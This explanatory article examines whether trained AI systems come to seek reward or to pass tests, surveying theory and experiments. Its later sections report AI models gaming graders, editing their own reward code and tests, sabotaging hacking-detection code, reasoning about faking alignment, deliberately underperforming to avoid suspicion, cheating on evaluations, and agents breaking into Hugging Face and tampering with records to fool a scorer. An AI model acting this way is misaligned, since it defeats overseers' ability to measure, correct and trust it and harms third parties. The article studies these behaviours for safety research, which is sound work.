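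### People as evidence for both sides

Turner and Byrnes both use humans as evidence but cite different facts. Turner uses people's indifference to fitness to rebut the argument that training must produce systems that want reward because it selects for high reward. This counterexample shows that the inference is invalid, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely.

Turner accepts that people are also the best evidence against his view. They learn from reward signals, and some of them seem to value the resulting experience strongly. He suspects that most people who weren't very hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. This is compatible with the surveys in which most people refused the experience machine, because entering the machine means giving up the rest of one's life, not just a pizza. He therefore expects capable systems to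 place some value on reward, but not to make it their main goal.

Byrnes uses drug addiction to show that a learner can come to pursue something mainly because it triggers the reward signal. But someone with an addiction wants heroin or a cigarette, and may never have heard of dopamine. This can still count as pursuing reward by Turner's definition if the person reliably chooses the drug over everything the reward system evolved to encourage. Most people with addictions would not qualify under a definition that requires an agent to think about its reward signal.

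The evidence from people and rats also fits Byrnes's condition about competing drives. Most people who try cocaine never become dependent on it, and most of Lenoir's rats chose sweet water over it. A system whose only drive was for its button would be more like a rat in a cage with a single lever. If designers gave a system many other drives before it found the button, the drug comparison would be much less alarming.

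### What training selects for

Turner argues that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward only when it reaches a red object, training selects equally for a desire for reward and a desire to reach red objects. Alex Mallen, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined what happens when reward and the things that accompany it don't always occur together. He proposed his behavioral selection model in December 2025 and extended it a month later in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*.

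In this argument, a motive is fit if it leads to behaviour that training keeps, so that the motive still influences the system when people use it. Suppose automatic tests determine a programming system's reward on 1,000 exercises, and on 50 of them the tests wrongly reject every honest solution. A system whose motive is to write correct programs can earn at most 950 rewards, while one whose motive is to pass the tests can earn 1,000, so training favours the second motive. If all the tests were correct, both systems could earn 1,000, and selection alone would give no reason to expect one motive over the other.

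Redwood Research groups the fittest motives into three families. Fitness-seekers want selection itself, or something that leads almost directly to it. Schemers want something else, such as power in the distant future, and seek selection as a means. The remaining systems have a kludge, a collection of narrower motives that together produce behaviour that training favours. In the example, a desire to write correct programs combined with a habit of faking answers when the tests are wrong would also earn 1,000. In relation to natural selection, people are closer to this last family, since hunger, lust and affection for children together kept their ancestors reproducing.

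A reward-seeker is only one type of fitness-seeker, because several steps lie between an action and its influence on later behaviour. The action leads to rewards. The training algorithm then combines those rewards into a score for the action, and uses the score to adjust the system. Finally, developers decide whether to release the system. A motive could aim at any of these steps:

| What the system wants | How it might behave |
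|---|---|
| High reward for the whole episode | Takes any safe opportunity to raise its reward, even if developers then discard it |
| A high score for the current action | Behaves the same way when one reward at the end covers every action, but has less reason to help its other actions |
| Influence after release | Gives up reward if a high reward would make developers discard it |

In standard reinforcement learning, the score for an action at time t is its return, the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

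Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Language models usually receive one reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, so training can't distinguish between the first two motives in the table. The difference could matter later. A system that cares only about its current action may be less dangerous, because it is hard to take over a computer network, let alone the world, with a single action. But such a system might still cooperate across actions, because once any one action gave it control of the reward, it could easily reward the others.

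Developers might detect a reward-seeker with a method Redwood Research calls an honest test. They give the system real control over its own training in an isolated environment and tell it so. A system that wants only immediate reward should set its reward to the maximum. One that wants influence after release should decline and go undetected, because it expects developers to discard it if it accepts. The test also fails if the system doesn't believe the offer.

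This makes it risky to keep retraining a system until it passes. If developers notice a reward-seeker and train against whatever gave it away, they may get a system that no longer wants reward, but they may also get one that distrusts honest tests or wants to avoid being discarded. Redwood Research worries more about the second outcome than about the original reward-seeker, which would at least have been easy to notice.

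The model is more useful for listing possible motives than for predicting which will appear. Motives from all three families can earn almost the same reward, so the result depends on which ones a network learns most easily. Redwood Research suggests that one simple goal may have an advantage because training strengthens it in many situations. It also suggests that a schemer's extra reasoning about the distant future could fade if it makes no difference during training. Both ideas are plausible, but neither is based on measurement. Developers can also change which motives earn high reward. If they tell a system during training that it may exploit faulty tests, a system that simply follows instructions can earn nearly as much as one that wants reward.

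Redwood Research expects real systems to have mixed motives, and considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will appear at all. It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do once it is deployed and no longer rewarded. It might act as if it were still in training, in case it is, or it might act on its other motives. Its behaviour in training may not show which it would do, because it would behave the same way in either case as long as it believed its actions would be rewarded.

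## Experiments and incidents with language models

Suppose a language model is asked for a program and writes one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. It might do this because it expects to earn reward in training. It might aim to pass the test, whether or not anyone trains it on the result. Or it might be repeating a habit that earlier rewards strengthened, without considering graders or rewards. Redwood Research excludes such habits from fitness-seeking, its term for pursuing whatever leads training to keep a system. It suspects the habits are less dangerous than fitness-seeking because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances.

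The cheating looks the same in all three cases, so counting how often a model cheats can't reveal which explanation is right. The explanations differ in what should happen when something changes:

| Explanation | The model comes to believe that the grader rewards something else | Training reward and a passing verdict require different actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for reward | It changes its behaviour | It goes for the reward |
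| Wish to pass the test | It changes its behaviour | It goes for the pass |
| Learned habit | It carries on much as before | It does what it has practised |

Researchers have recently managed to change a model's beliefs about its grader. Separating reward from a passing verdict is harder.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. A program scored each summary by how closely its wording matched a reference summary.

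In one version of the experiment, the model only did the task, and its reward was the outside score. In a second, it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but its reward was still the outside score. In the third, its reward was its own grade.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside score determined the reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so using them as the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. On film reviews, which have clear right answers, the inflation was only about 0.20 even when the grades determined the reward.

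The scoring may explain part of the other 0.55. A good summary that uses different words from the reference gets a low score, so a model that graded it fairly would look overconfident.

Africa and Ting also prove that controlling the reward is the best policy under certain conditions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action always produces an observed reward of 1 and is always available, while honest work averages at most some lower amount, r_task. Write Q for the total discounted reward from taking an action now and choosing the best actions afterwards. Then

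Q(manipulate) − Q(work) ≥ 1 − r_task

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, manipulating forever for a reward of 1 per step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. If honest work averages 0.2 per step, one step of it followed by manipulation is worth at most 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. The difference is at least 0.8 whatever the discount, so even an agent that cares only about its next reward should manipulate. But the proof assumes that manipulation never fails and carries no penalty. It also doesn't show that training will find the best policy, and Metoyer's simulated learners often missed the policy that would have earned them the most.

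The experiment suggests that the models inflated their grades out of learned habit. They received the same grading instructions whether or not the grade counted, so they couldn't have learned from the instructions that a high grade would earn reward. Whenever a model gave itself a high grade, training made high grades more likely, much as the current made Olds's rats more likely to press the lever. The low accuracy can also be explained without a motive, because a reward based on the model's own grade carried no information about whether the answer was right. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Researchers could test this explanation by reversing the rule, so that low grades earned reward, and telling the trained model. If it had only a habit, it would keep giving high grades until further training changed that habit.

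### Altering the reward code

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the first demonstration that training a language model on tasks it can game may lead it to alter its own reward. The early tasks rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's politics. In a later one, it could earn reward by editing a checklist to make unfinished work appear complete. The researchers then gave the model access to code that computed its reward, a situation it had not encountered in training.

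The model altered that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never altered the code in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. Retraining the first model not to flatter or cheat on the early tasks reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

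In one published transcript, the model reasoned that its reward was always 0 and that editing the code would solve this, which is direct evidence that it wanted reward, at least in that trial. However, the earlier tasks had also taught the model to edit files that recorded its success, and a broad habit of doing so could account for most of the 45 cases. The study showed that such behaviour can spread from milder forms of cheating. Because the study made the reward code easy to reach, the low rate is weak evidence of how often a model would look for that code unprompted.

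### Cheating on real training tasks

Denison and colleagues designed their tasks for the experiment. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used programming tasks from the company's real training. They gave a model documents describing ways to fake success on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to use them.

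Around the time it began cheating regularly, the model also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

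When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the reward rule was unchanged and the model still cheated on more than 99 per cent of tasks. A model with permission to cheat can do so while following instructions, but without permission it has to disregard what its developers want. Training seems to have strengthened the model's reason for cheating as well as the cheating itself, as Turner's account of reward would predict.

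None of the three explanations fits these results well. The results fit better with a broader change in the model's behavior, which depends on how it interprets its own cheating. A narrow habit of faking test results wouldn't spread to sabotaging a detection tool. Reward-seeking could explain the sabotage if the model was protecting its chances of cheating later, but then permission to cheat should not have made so much difference.

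### Reasoning about graders

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning sometimes mentions graders and rewards that nobody has told the model about. In March 2026 OpenAI published a study by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of how such reasoning develops. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, before any safety training.

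Metagaming is a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, even if the model is wrong about them. For example, a model may wonder whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. The term comes from tabletop games, where it refers to players using knowledge their characters lack.

Metagaming increased during training in tests of both ability and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). In alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this part of the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming also grew in a test where the length of the reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

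The incentives in a test affected what the model wrote. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would stop developers from releasing it, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. As training went on, it mentioned being evaluated more often. These mentions didn't increase when a low score would prevent release instead. If they were a habit unrelated to the model's situation, they would presumably have increased under both rules.

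The model rarely managed to cheat in training during this period, so successful cheating can't explain most of the increase. OpenAI also ran some of MacDiarmid's tests on the model and found no misbehaviour. Reasoning about graders can therefore increase without the broad change that Anthropic observed.

The model's wording doesn't show whether it wanted reward or wanted to pass the evaluation. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and sometimes referred to "the evaluation" and "the training environment" in the same passage. In one case it wrote that it cared only about its grade for the current conversation, which would fit either motive. OpenAI concludes that the model's reasons for misbehaving can't be read directly from its chain of thought.

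It is also unclear how later training changed this reasoning. In a test that pressed the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 per cent of samples to 2.7 per cent by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for better reasons, or it may have stopped writing about the grader. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use, and OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of the ChatGPT replies it sampled.

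*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects similar evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Early in training, Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted its answer accordingly. A program that monitored activity inside the model also found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

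Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model with only a habit of getting the highest score would have submitted the perfect answers, so Mythos was apparently reasoning about how someone would judge its work.

The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is causal as well as correlational. Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside the model that represented the grader. When researchers pushed the model's activity away from this pattern, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. The model was therefore using information about the grader to earn reward. This doesn't establish what the model's goal was, because a student who only wants to understand an assignment would also do worse without knowing how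 the teacher will mark it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI or Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, devised an experiment to check whether a model's behaviour was more than habit. They changed the model's beliefs about what its grader rewarded and measured whether its behaviour changed to match, which a mere habit should not do.

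The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what a grader rewarded. The documents didn't describe AI systems acting on this information, so a model couldn't copy such behaviour from them. The researchers didn't state the grader's preferences in a prompt because the model might not believe an odd claim, or might treat it as a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised a choice between the grader and users as a test and wrote code the way users preferred.

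A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style might infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. To rule this out, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. For example, one copy might learn that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other copy the reverse. They then compared how often each copy used double quotation marks:

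Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

R₁ is the rate in the copy that believes the grader rewards double marks, and R₂ is the rate in the other copy. Δ is positive if the model sides with the grader, negative if it sides with users, and about zero if it has a fixed habit. The logarithm is useful because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further towards that limit.

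To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of the three a version had been trained to please. It partly failed for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

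They then applied the method to four saved versions of o3 from the same stretch of training that OpenAI had studied. They trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three features of coding style, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Over 14 sets of programming tests, later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and an invented European law. The versions' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Those choices should have changed too if later versions had merely absorbed documents more easily. However, the increase was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tests.

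A more serious version of the experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

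In both conditions, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. After reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before seeing any documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The results were similar in a test about falsifying records.

This is the best evidence against the view that models only repeat habits, because a model can't have practised responding to facts that researchers invented after its training. It might have learned a more general procedure of working out what the grader scores highly and producing it, much as the network in the lever example learned to use past rewards as clues. This is close to what Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking, which they define as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader. Their definition covers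 graders that train the model, only test it or monitor it in use, so the experiment can't distinguish seeking reward from trying to pass. These versions of o3 also had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model would behave.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that outside researchers had trained to cheat. For gpt-oss-120b, that training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. The test measured a harmless style choice and offered no opportunity to cheat, so the model had evidently learned more than specific ways of cheating. The increase was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

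### A score that depends on cheating

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. It exploited faults in the tests or used prohibited methods, so the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

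| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of the model's abilities.

METR tested the finished model, and passing one of its tests brings no reward in training. Cheating in these tests therefore seems easier to explain by habit or a wish to pass than by a wish for reward, though a reward-seeking model might also cheat if it couldn't tell testing from training or acted as if it were still being trained. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Such cues can trigger habits, but they would also influence a model trying to work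 out what the scorer will accept. Habit probably isn't the whole explanation, because METR observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation itself.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so open, since OpenAI's monitoring would then probably catch more serious problems as well. It would worry more if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide them. (OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR reports making no changes to its conclusions as a result.)

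### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

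The benchmark's creators estimate that nobody can complete 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks in the required way, and many of the agents had such tasks. The agents soon worked out answers by other means, but believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject those answers. In fact, OpenAI used no such scorer and would have accepted the answers they already had.

Wijk and colleagues had AI systems identify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

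| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the task required it to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

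The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main motive for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough, because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully and found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Still, 97 out of 100 would be a high count even if many of the classifications were wrong.

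A wish to pass the test best explains the agents' interest in the scorer. If they had only had a habit of submitting any answer that matched, they would have submitted what they had. Instead they acted on a detailed but false theory of how the scorer worked. Højmark and colleagues gave models false beliefs about a grader, and the models' behaviour followed those beliefs. Here the agents formed the false belief themselves, but there was no comparison group with a different belief.

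The attempts at concealment also fit this explanation. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own work. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent said it aimed to fool the automated scorer rather than people. None of the motives in the table involves changing the agent's own training, which a reward-seeker might try if it saw an opportunity.

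The agents' cooperation is harder to explain. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that could help only other agents. Many of these expected the scorer to reject them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose, but agents also shared discoveries freely when they had nothing to gain. An agent that cared only about the scorer's verdict on its own work wouldn't do this. A researcher mentioned that the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training, which suggests that they cooperated out of habit. They may also have believed that they shared a reward. Redwood Research points out that a single reward can cover actions in several transcripts, so an agent with this belief would help the others even if it wanted only reward. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so they can't say which explanation is right.

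Agents often wrote that the attack went beyond their task, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain it. Some also questioned whether it was ethical. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part and another that stopped a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Most agents carried on, and one reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same thing.

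### Separating reward from a passing verdict

Redwood Research's account of reward-seekers suggests an experiment that would distinguish wanting reward from wanting to pass the tests. A fault in the training system would let a model raise the reward used in training, even while its program still failed the tests and its recorded score stayed low. A model that wants the reward used in training would exploit the fault, while one that wants to pass would repair the program or fake the test results. A model with a habit of recognising test cases would probably keep doing that.

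Researchers could also adapt the invented documents to teach one copy of a model that a certain grader's scores determine its training, and another copy that developers discard the scores. Both sets of documents would describe a grader that prefers double quotation marks and users who prefer single ones. If only the first copy followed the grader's preference, that would suggest a wish for reward, but if both did, it would suggest a wish to pass. The experiment would need models that consistently distinguish these situations, and o3's loose use of "reward", "grade" and "score" suggests that some may not.

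A model that clearly prefers reward might value it for its own sake, or might seek it to stop developers from changing some other goal. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish these cases. Redwood Research's honest tests could in principle distinguish them, because a model protecting another goal would have reason to decline an offer of control over its reward.

A model offered a reward may spend its effort working out why it was offered. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that speculated at length about the purpose of its environment after almost any mention of reward. It considered what the developers would want it to think they wanted, and its reasoning became so layered that it could support nearly any interpretation. Invented documents partly avoid this problem because the model never reads the claim in a prompt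 where it might suspect a trick. Højmark and colleagues searched their transcripts and found no clear cases of models doubting beliefs they had acquired this way.
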